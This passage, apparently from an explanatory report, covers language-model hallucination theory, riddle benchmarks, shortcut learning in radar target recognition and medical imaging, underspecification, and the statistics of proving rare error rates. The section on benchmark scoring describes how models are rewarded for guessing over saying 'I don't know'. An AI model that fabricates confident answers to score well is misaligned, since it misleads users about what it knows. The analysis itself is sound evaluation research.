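where sr is the fraction of training examples whose question occurs only once with an answer, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question. They summarize the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. That is accurate only for very large N. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum of 18 percent for 100 million examples and about 8 percent for one million. For 10,000 examples the minimum falls below zero, so the formula gives no information.

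### Assumptions and objections

The result on facts seen once assumes the facts are independent, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, and that there is only one way to state each fact. The theory also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, but they expect a mismatch to cause more errors. They count every answer as either valid or wrong, without distinguishing a small slip from a complete fabrication.

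Some errors have causes other than rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the question. Language models receive text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and found one D. Better reasoning removed this error, but it would not reveal a stranger's birthday.

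Kalai and colleagues reject the claim, made by several writers, that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would imitate its training text poorly, and δ would be large. Other theorists have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. These results are compatible, because the database system avoids errors by giving up nearly everything else a language model can do.

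Another difficulty is how to define truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version largely avoids this problem because its valid responses can include true statements that the training source never contains. But its result on facts seen once still applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other facts.

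### Scoring that rewards guesses

Developers train base models further before release, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

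The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 9 = −7. Guessing then has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On the HalluLens results described earlier, GPT-4o gets 53 points per 100 questions and Llama gets 32 if there is no penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, Llama gets 20 and GPT-4o gets 10.

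The incentive to guess is real, but Kalai and colleagues base their argument on that incentive, not on an experiment in which new scoring made models hallucinate less. Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer, regardless of how public benchmarks score it. Letting a model search for information helps with rare facts, but if the search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

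### The surgeon riddle

In other errors, the model gives a wrong answer even though the question contains the right one. Stadelmann and colleagues' main example is the altered surgeon riddle described earlier, in which the model said the surgeon was the boy's mother instead of his father. The model explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men. That explanation fits the original riddle, in which the father has died in a car accident and the surgeon is the mother.

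Suppose the training text contains 1,000 versions of the riddle, of which 995 are the original and five are the altered one. A model that responds only to the wording the two versions share does best by giving "mother" a probability of 99.5 percent. To get the other five right, it has to change its answer based on a few words about the father, which lowers its average loss only slightly.

Stadelmann and colleagues call the wrong answer entirely plausible for a system built on current machine learning. However, a model that had learned the probabilities accurately would answer "father", because text that describes the surgeon as the boy's father very rarely goes on to call him the mother. The model instead gave the likely answer to the famous riddle, which differs from the question it was asked.

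Claude Sonnet 4 made a similar mistake in May 2025. In Ludditus' *Claude's dirty secrets* (2025), a blogger gave it a version of the riddle with an "emphatically male" surgeon who is also the boy's father. The model answered that the boy must have two fathers, and it failed again after a hint about classic puzzles. There is little evidence on whether the newest models still fail this riddle. A correct answer would prove little now, because the altered version and its solution are also on the web.

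Tests with many altered riddles are more informative. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models, the latest from May 2025, on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often repeating the solution to the original. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped, but the models still did worse on the altered versions.

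Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each:

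| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about 91 percent of the models' errors on altered riddles, the answer relied on a trick that the alteration had removed. When given the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked to continue the text, models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail on the altered version. This is good evidence that the remembered answer displaces the correct one.

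All nine models answered without the extended reasoning that many of them offer, so the gap may be smaller in normal use. Extended reasoning does not prevent all such errors, since the model in the surgeon example from Stadelmann and colleagues was a reasoning model. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested newer models and reports that GPT-6.1 solved 74.8 percent of 255 puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1 percent. Those scores may not show how the models would do on altered puzzles, because the benchmark uses genuine ones and the riddle experiment found that models can do well on genuine puzzles and badly on altered ones.

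### Does the theory predict which errors will occur?

These cases illustrate Stadelmann and colleagues' argument that a model's errors look senseless to people but follow from how machine learning works. Models return the output that is most likely given their training data, whereas people also reason about causes and use common sense. Stadelmann and colleagues compare a model to a DJ, who can mix existing recordings skilfully but could never have invented grunge by mixing. They argue that operators who understand this will expect such errors and check the model's output for them.

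The riddle experiment supports the thesis as an explanation of the types of error models make. Fascendini and colleagues reasoned that a model that matches surface patterns would answer as if there were a trick even when there was none, and all nine models did worse on the altered riddles. A tester could use the same reasoning to look for errors on questions that closely resemble famous ones.

The thesis is much weaker at explaining individual errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a product of machine learning, but it correctly took the large majority of altered riddles literally. If a model answers "father" to the surgeon riddle, that is also the most likely continuation of the text, so the thesis fits either answer. The thesis also gives no reason to expect the error described earlier, in which a language model ordered an extra bus more often when the correct number of buses was prime.

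Measuring memorization narrows the search for errors only a little. In the riddle experiment, a one-unit rise in the memorization score multiplied the odds of a correct answer to the altered riddle by 0.76. If a model would otherwise get an altered riddle right half the time, that lowers its chance to about 43 percent.

Counting rare cases in the training data is more promising, and it works if the rare cases fall into categories people can name. The engineers of the launcher detector could count their images by vehicle type, season and region, and collect more where they had few. But Feldman warns that the groups in his theory need not match any category people use, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data. An image of a launcher on an open road at noon could belong to one of these rare groups, even though an analyst would call it typical and the engineers would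 have counted plenty of images like it.

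## How can a model pass its test for the wrong reasons?

A test counts right answers, regardless of what the model relied on to produce them. Suppose one launcher detector responds to the vehicle and another responds to the ground under it. If both are right on 98 percent of the test images, they get the same score, and the difference goes unnoticed until a launcher appears on different ground. A model can learn to rely on the wrong feature because that feature happens to predict the label in the training data. The same training procedure can also produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently on other data.

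### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but has no lasting connection with it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on test pictures made in the same way, so nobody can tell from the score which one the network has learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions.

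Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. The model had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. It could then make reasonably good predictions based on how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

A shortcut that works on the training set also works on a held-out test set because both come from the same collection. Suppose 97 percent of the launchers in the invented example stood on concrete when the engineers photographed them, and only 3 percent of the other vehicles did. A rule that ignores the vehicle and reports a launcher wherever there is concrete would be right on 97 percent of the training images and about 97 percent of test images picked at random from the same collection. A larger test set would only measure that figure more precisely.

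Under ideal conditions, the link between launchers and concrete holds, so the rule fails only on exceptions to it. Some of those errors would be surprising. For example, an analyst would easily spot a launcher on an open road at noon, but the rule would always miss it. The rule would also miss every launcher in a region without concrete.

In an old, unverified machine learning story that Geirhos and colleagues call the "tank legend", a network was trained to spot tanks among trees and passed its test, but failed on new photographs. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. A real military dataset provides much better evidence.

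### Recognizing vehicles by the ground around them

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. Sandia National Laboratory made the images in the 1990s with funding from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It used synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes that a moving antenna receives into a picture of the ground and works at night and in any weather. Each image shows one vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, whose echoes radar engineers call "clutter".

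The MSTAR collection has ten classes: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four light armoured vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. In the standard test, a model trains on radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and then classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks have scored about 99 percent on this test for several years.

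Researchers also use harder tests, under what they call extended operating conditions. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists these conditions as large changes in viewing angle, in the position of movable parts, or in the version of the vehicle, but does not include a change of background. Scores are hard to compare between papers because the tests vary. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, counts more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones.

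As early as 2004, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed that several recognition methods did well on the MSTAR benchmark by using background clutter that was the same in the training and test images. They warned against assuming that the results would hold in real conditions.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2020), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR images and then blacked out parts of the test images. Its accuracy was 98 percent on whole images, 27 percent with the vehicle hidden and 33 percent with the background clutter hidden. Hiding the clutter lowered accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The results varied greatly by class. The network recognized every BTR-70 in whole images and 70 percent of them from the clutter alone, but only 6 percent from the vehicle alone. It recognized 99 percent of ZSU-23-4s from the vehicle alone.

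Some of this damage may come from the black patches, because the network had never seen an image with a hole in it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, avoided most of this problem by training separate networks on masked images and testing each with the same mask. For the background-only version, Shaya removed a large square around the vehicle, which on MSTAR left only a frame 16 pixels wide. The same experiment covered ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. The accuracies are averages over three training runs:

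| | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR row, the ground alone is enough to identify the vehicle about three times in four. A network trained on whole images may still not use the ground, because the vehicle alone is enough 98.5 percent of the time. The last row is better evidence that networks use the background. In new scenes, networks trained with the background visible scored 8 points lower than networks that had never seen it, so the background must have influenced their answers. Accuracy in new scenes was still only 30.8 percent with the background removed, so this shortcut explains only part of the failure.

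The middle row probably overstates how informative the background would be for a new picture of the same scene, because the ATRNet-STAR test for familiar scenes splits the images at random into training and test sets. Shaya notes that pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some of them in both sets.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each part of the image contributed in networks that had trained on whole MSTAR images. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. The players here are the clutter C, the target T (the vehicle) and its shadow S. The contribution of the clutter is

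φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

where v is the network's score for the right class when it receives only the listed regions and random noise fills the rest (∅ means noise everywhere). Each bracket is the gain from revealing the clutter at a certain stage, and the weights average these gains over every order in which one could reveal the three regions.

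The clutter accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution in eight networks with test accuracies between 93 and 98 percent. Its share was highest, at 50 percent, in the most accurate network, where the vehicle accounted for only 27 percent.

The ground can reveal a vehicle's class because the vehicles were not placed at random. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echoes. They found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differed between classes and followed the same pattern in the training and test images. When they randomized this ratio, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger networks still used its texture.

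*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), however, reports that a network trained on MSTAR used information from the target rather than the ground. Both results could be right, since the target and the ground each carry enough information for a good score, and different networks may rely on them to different degrees.

### A shortcut created by adding data

Adding images can also create a shortcut if the new images cover only some of the classes. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images taken at 15 degrees and tested them at 60 degrees, where they recognized 22.4 percent of vehicles. In another version, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at both angles and the other ten had them only at 15 degrees, with the same total number of images per type. Accuracy at 60 degrees rose to 68.6 percent for the 30 types but fell to 9.0 percent for the other ten.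 The networks labelled about 90 percent of the images of those ten types as one of the 30.

According to Shaya, the networks learned to treat the look of a 60-degree image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. If drone images behave the same way, an army that adds winter pictures of every vehicle except one rare launcher could make its detector worse at recognizing that launcher in winter, even though the overall score would probably rise.

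### Many models with the same score

In the MSTAR example, a network can reach nearly the same score by relying on the vehicle alone or on the vehicle and the ground together. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, study this situation in general. Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2022, makes the earlier idea of underspecification more precise. A training procedure is underspecified if the following set contains many models:

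F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

Here F contains every model the procedure could return, R(f) is again the expected error, R_min is the lowest expected error of any model in F, and ε is a small tolerance. A procedure that checks only the test score cannot distinguish between the models in F*. The model it returns depends on details that nobody chose for their effect on the model's behaviour, such as the starting values of the parameters.

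D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology, using data simulated from the same equations as the model being fitted. The model has two parameters, the rate of transmission β and the average duration of an infection D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine that difference and little else. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but with the first pair the epidemic peaks with about 30 percent of the population infectious at once, and with the second, less than 5 percent.

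The researchers looked for the same problem in neural networks by training the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that starts the computer's random number generator and so determines, for instance, the network's initial parameters. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal test scores, then ran stress tests, which use cases chosen or built to probe a particular behaviour.

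For ImageNet they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network that had already trained on 300 million other images, by adapting it to ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests included artificially degraded photographs and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

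| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much as on the ordinary test, and two copies picked at random would typically differ by almost three percentage points. Scores on the ordinary test were little or no help in predicting which copies would do better on the degraded images, and a copy that did well on one kind of damage did not reliably do well on another.

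Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds also disagreed on the ordinary test, ImageNet. Two copies gave different answers on 16 percent of its images, on average, and on 51 percent of the ObjectNet images. Changing the seed left the number of errors almost the same but changed which images the network got wrong. The ImageNet test images came from the same source as the training images, so distribution shift cannot explain the disagreement on them.

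However, the seed accounts for only a small part of the poor results on the stress tests. Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, and the differences between copies were small compared with the fall in accuracy from 76 to 20 percent. D'Amour and colleagues call changing the seed a conservative way to look for underspecification, because it explores only a few members of F*.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) added a penalty during training that forces models to rely on different features from one another. In one experiment, three models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures while relying on different parts of the picture.

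### Retinal images and a new camera

D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a medical model intended for real use. It detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, and its training images came from the United States and India. The researchers trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last phase of training, then tested them on 3,712 images from the usual cameras and 287 from a camera type absent from the training data.

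The measure of performance was the area under the curve, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area under the curve varied more between versions of the model on images from the new camera than on the ordinary test set. A smaller test set also produces more variation by chance, but chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time (p = 0.007).

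Two of the versions also differed in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. Their calibration was nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. A clinic that set a referral threshold using one version could not safely keep it for the other, even though both had passed the same test.

The experiment covers only ten models and one new camera, so it shows that the problem can occur in a medical product but gives little evidence of how large it usually is.

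### When the data conflict with the task

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data and the task conflict. Their example of structural failure is a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, sometimes using information not in the photograph. The ink therefore improves predictions on the training data, and a model must use it to get the best possible test score. But the ink will be missing in a clinic that uses the model before a doctor has marked any lesions.

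In a structural failure, a model that works as intended would get a lower test score than one that uses the shortcut. Under underspecification, F* may well contain a model that works as intended, but nothing in the procedure selects it over the others. To fix their structural failure, the skin cancer developers would need different data, such as photographs taken before anyone drew on the skin, and should accept a lower score on the old test. An underspecified procedure instead needs a further constraint on the model, and D'Amour and colleagues' findings suggest that adding one need not lower the score.

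On MSTAR, networks trained on the vehicle alone scored 98.5 percent and networks trained on whole images scored 99.1 percent, so ignoring the ground lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. But a team that picks the highest score would tend to pick a network that uses the ground.

Retraining with new seeds helps tell the problems apart. If the copies fail to different degrees, the procedure is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way, the data may conflict with the task, but the network's design can also be the cause. In the pictures of stars and moons, shape and position predicted the label equally well, and the network learned position because of its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut.

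Experiments with language models suggest that the seed can affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each of the five models 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. But they differed in how closely their associations of professions with men or women followed US employment figures, a shortcut the task does not require. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

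### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into groups and compares the model's performance across them. They ran one on ten versions of a model for skin conditions, grouping patients by skin type. Accuracy for one of the darker types varied between versions somewhat more than chance would explain, although the researchers call this result exploratory.

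Grouping the launcher test images by type of ground would show that the model relies on concrete to identify launchers. About 150 of the 5,000 launchers would be on other ground, and the model would miss all of them. But the engineers would have to think to record the type of ground, and 150 images are enough to reveal the problem only because the model misses every launcher in them.

A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as the images from the new retinal camera or the pixelated photographs. For the detector, the engineers could use images from another drone's camera or from a different region. Such a test can show that a model fails under the new conditions, but the average score may not show why.

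A contrastive test changes one thing in an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. The engineers could cut a launcher out of its picture and paste it onto grass, sand and asphalt. If the model's answer changes with the ground, they have found the cause. They would also need to check that the pasting does not affect the model, for example by pasting the launcher back onto concrete.

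The three tests are limited because someone has to suspect a particular feature before they can test for it. Researchers found the problem in MSTAR because they thought to hide the vehicle.

### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

Pretraining, or training a model on a large, general dataset before adapting it to a particular task, seems a plausible remedy because a model trained on images of vehicles on every kind of ground should be less likely to associate them with one kind. The ImageNet results partly support this. BiT, which was pretrained on 300 million images, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, and its copies disagreed with each other less often. But they still disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet images, and they varied more than the copies of ResNet-50 did when the contrast was altered.

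All the BiT copies also started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment could not show the effect of repeating the pretraining. The BERT experiment did repeat it, and the five pretrained models differed systematically in how much they relied on the gender shortcut. An army that adapts a commercial model to its own task starts from a single pretraining run, and varying the seed during adaptation will not show how much the adapted model's behavior depends on that run.

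Shaya tested whether pretraining on radar images reduces reliance on the background by comparing SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, with the ordinary network, which was pretrained only on photographs. SARATR-X matched the ordinary network's 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent and the ordinary network scored 73.3 percent. SARATR-X also scored about 4 points higher on backgrounds from ATRNet-STAR.

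The experiment shows that the radar model can extract more information from a background when it has nothing else to train on, which is slightly different from Shaya's conclusion that the model relies more on the background. The scene-change test measures reliance more directly. In that test, SARATR-X scored 16.8 percent with whole images and 26.1 percent with the vehicle alone, so including the background lowered its score by about 9 points, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. This is good evidence that pretraining on radar images did not remove the shortcut, but weak evidence that it made the shortcut worse. The study is a single-author preprint and covers one radar model, adapted in one way.

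Large language models have a similar weakness. In the riddle experiment described earlier, they relied on familiar wording as a shortcut, especially when they had memorized the riddle. More pretraining could therefore strengthen some shortcuts while weakening others.

Teney and colleagues argue that scaling up data and models is not enough to ensure that a model relies on the right feature. If two features predict the label equally well in all the data, more of the same data will not show which one the task requires. New data help when they separate the features, as pictures of launchers on grass and of buses on concrete would. A very large collection may contain such pictures, but for rare military equipment somebody will probably have to take them.

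### Replacing one model with another

Two models with equal test scores can behave differently, even if they are versions of the same product. Suppose the engineers add some winter images to the launcher detector's training set, retrain it, and again get a score of 98 percent. The old and new versions each make 200 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, but they could share all of those mistakes or none. If the old version also passed a stress test with launchers on grass, we can't assume the new one would, because retraining may have produced a different member of F*.

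The new version therefore needs its own stress tests. Engineers also need to repeat the tests if they retrain on the same images with a new seed, but not if they only copy the frozen parameters to another hundred drones.

The engineers could also use the variation by training ten versions and keeping the one that does best on the stress tests. They would then need new stress-test images to estimate its performance, because the best result is usually partly due to luck.

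## How many test cases would it take to rule out a rare error?

No finite test can rule out a rare error. If a model makes no mistakes on a test, the result only puts an upper limit on its error rate, and that limit falls slowly as the test grows. It takes about 30,000 cases without a mistake to show that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases. Some safety requirements are thousands of times stricter, so engineers also use simulation, staged hard cases and statistical forecasts, each of which rests on further assumptions.

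### The rule of three

Suppose a model errs on a fraction p of cases, and the test cases are independent and come from the same source as the cases in use. The chance that the model gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

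p ≈ 3/n

If a model's true error rate were above 3/n, it would get through n test cases without a mistake less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, a model would have to get through 30,000 cases without a mistake.

A test plan that allows one error needs more cases, about 47,000 for the same limit, because the bound is then about 4.7/n.

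Good models will often fail such a test. A model that errs once in 20,000 cases has half the permitted error rate, but only a 22 percent chance of getting all 30,000 cases right. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a model would need a true error rate of about 1 in 600,000.

The invented launcher detector made 200 mistakes on 10,000 images, so its overall error rate is far above these limits. But the rule also applies to a single kind of mistake. Suppose the detector never mistook an ambulance for a launcher in the 5,000 test images of vehicles other than launchers. It could still make that mistake on up to 3 in 5,000 such vehicles, or up to six times a day if it scans 10,000 of them daily.

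### Small groups of cases

The bound is much weaker for a group with few test images. If the detector classifies all 20 images of one vehicle type correctly, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14 percent. For the unusual launcher variant with three images in the test set, classifying all three correctly would give an upper bound of 63 percent.

To show that a model's error rate on a vehicle type is below 1 percent, an army needs 299 images of that type, all classified correctly. For 40 types, that comes to about 12,000 images, and more if the army wants to show the same for each kind of weather or terrain.

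Some image types will also get perfect scores by luck. If the model's true error rate is 10 percent for every type, it has a 12 percent chance of getting all 20 images of a given type right, so about five of the 40 types would have a perfect score.

### Very high reliability

Butler and Finelli of NASA applied similar reasoning to aircraft control computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

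The requirement is so hard to test partly because a flight computer handles so many inputs. At ten per second, it handles 360,000 in ten hours, so the chance of failure on each one has to be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input per day, testing it at ten inputs per second would take 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million years. The test would still need more than 400 million inputs, and for an image classifier, each would need a correct label.

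Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should conclude from a long run without failures. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the time it has already run without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50 percent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 percent.

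Knowing something about how engineers built the system can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the test then contributes little. If the requirement is a typical time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, then to be confident after the test, an observer essentially has to believe from the start that the system meets the requirement. A good record with earlier products helps only modestly. If a development method has succeeded eight times out of eight, their formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past successes, gives a 90 percent chance that it will succeed again.

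Combining two models could reduce the number of test cases needed, but testers would need evidence that the models' errors are independent. If they are, and each model errs once in 1,000 cases, both will err on the same case only once in a million. Testers could check each model's error rate with about 3,000 cases. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are harder than others. As described earlier, image classifiers with different training also tend to fail on the same pictures.

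These requirements are less extreme than they look. Littlewood and Strigini note that at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one over 30 years. They add that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civilian ones, because armed forces accept some risk of malfunction in exchange for protection from the enemy.

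In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say their basic message still holds, but they reject the numerical limits that other writers have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much a test can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

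That is the best case, since it assumes nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would support the equivalent claim about injuries.

Driverless cars have since covered nearly the distance needed in the best case, where no one dies. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a news article, mentions one death, of a motorcyclist who hit a Waymo car from behind and was then struck by another vehicle. The benchmark includes every road death regardless of fault, so this one counts. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435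 million miles.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) says Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately. Comparing more common events takes fewer miles. According to Clubic, a study of only 50 million miles by a US insurers' research institute found that Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers.

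Waymo had to decide that its cars were safe enough before most of this evidence existed, because most of it came from running the service. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a participant who co-wrote a reanalysis of Kalra and Paddock's problem argues that it is more realistic to ask how far driving raises the confidence engineers already had. Strong claims remain hard to prove with that approach too.

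### Simulation and deliberately hard cases

Fast computers can simulate far more driving than any fleet could do. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in their follow-up that this has made very long tests feasible, but they say other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks each answer is right.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) gives the example of a car about to enter a roundabout while another is going around it. The two may collide if the entering car does not yield. If the distances between simulated cars differ from those in real traffic, the simulation can underestimate the crash rate. Running it for longer would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

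Testers can also choose more hard cases than would occur naturally and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) explains it for accident rates. If P(x) is how often situation x occurs in normal use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, each failure in that situation counts with a weight of

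P(x) / q(x)

Suppose one image in 5,000 in the launcher example shows a launcher chained to a railway wagon. The engineers build a test of 1,000 images, half of which show such scenes, and the model fails on 50 of those 500. Each failure has a weight of (1/5,000)/(1/2), or 1/2,500, so these scenes add (50 × 1/2,500)/1,000, or 1 in 50,000, to the overall error rate. The engineers would have needed about 2.5 million randomly chosen images to find 500 such scenes.

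This saving depends on knowing how often the scenes occur. If the true figure is one in 500, the estimate is ten times too low. The method also misses failures in scenes that nobody thought to include. If the test includes too few scenes of a kind that causes many failures, a single failure can have so much weight that the estimate varies widely between tests.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this last problem is severe in realistic traffic, where a dangerous situation depends on many vehicles moving over time. They say that many existing methods are therefore limited to short scenes with few moving objects. Learning to generate dangerous scenes is also difficult, because nearly all driving data is uneventful. If only one moment in a million is dangerous, they calculate that the random variation in the training signal can be at least a million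 times larger than if the model learned from dangerous moments alone. (The calculation assumes that ordinary moments contribute nothing useful on average.)

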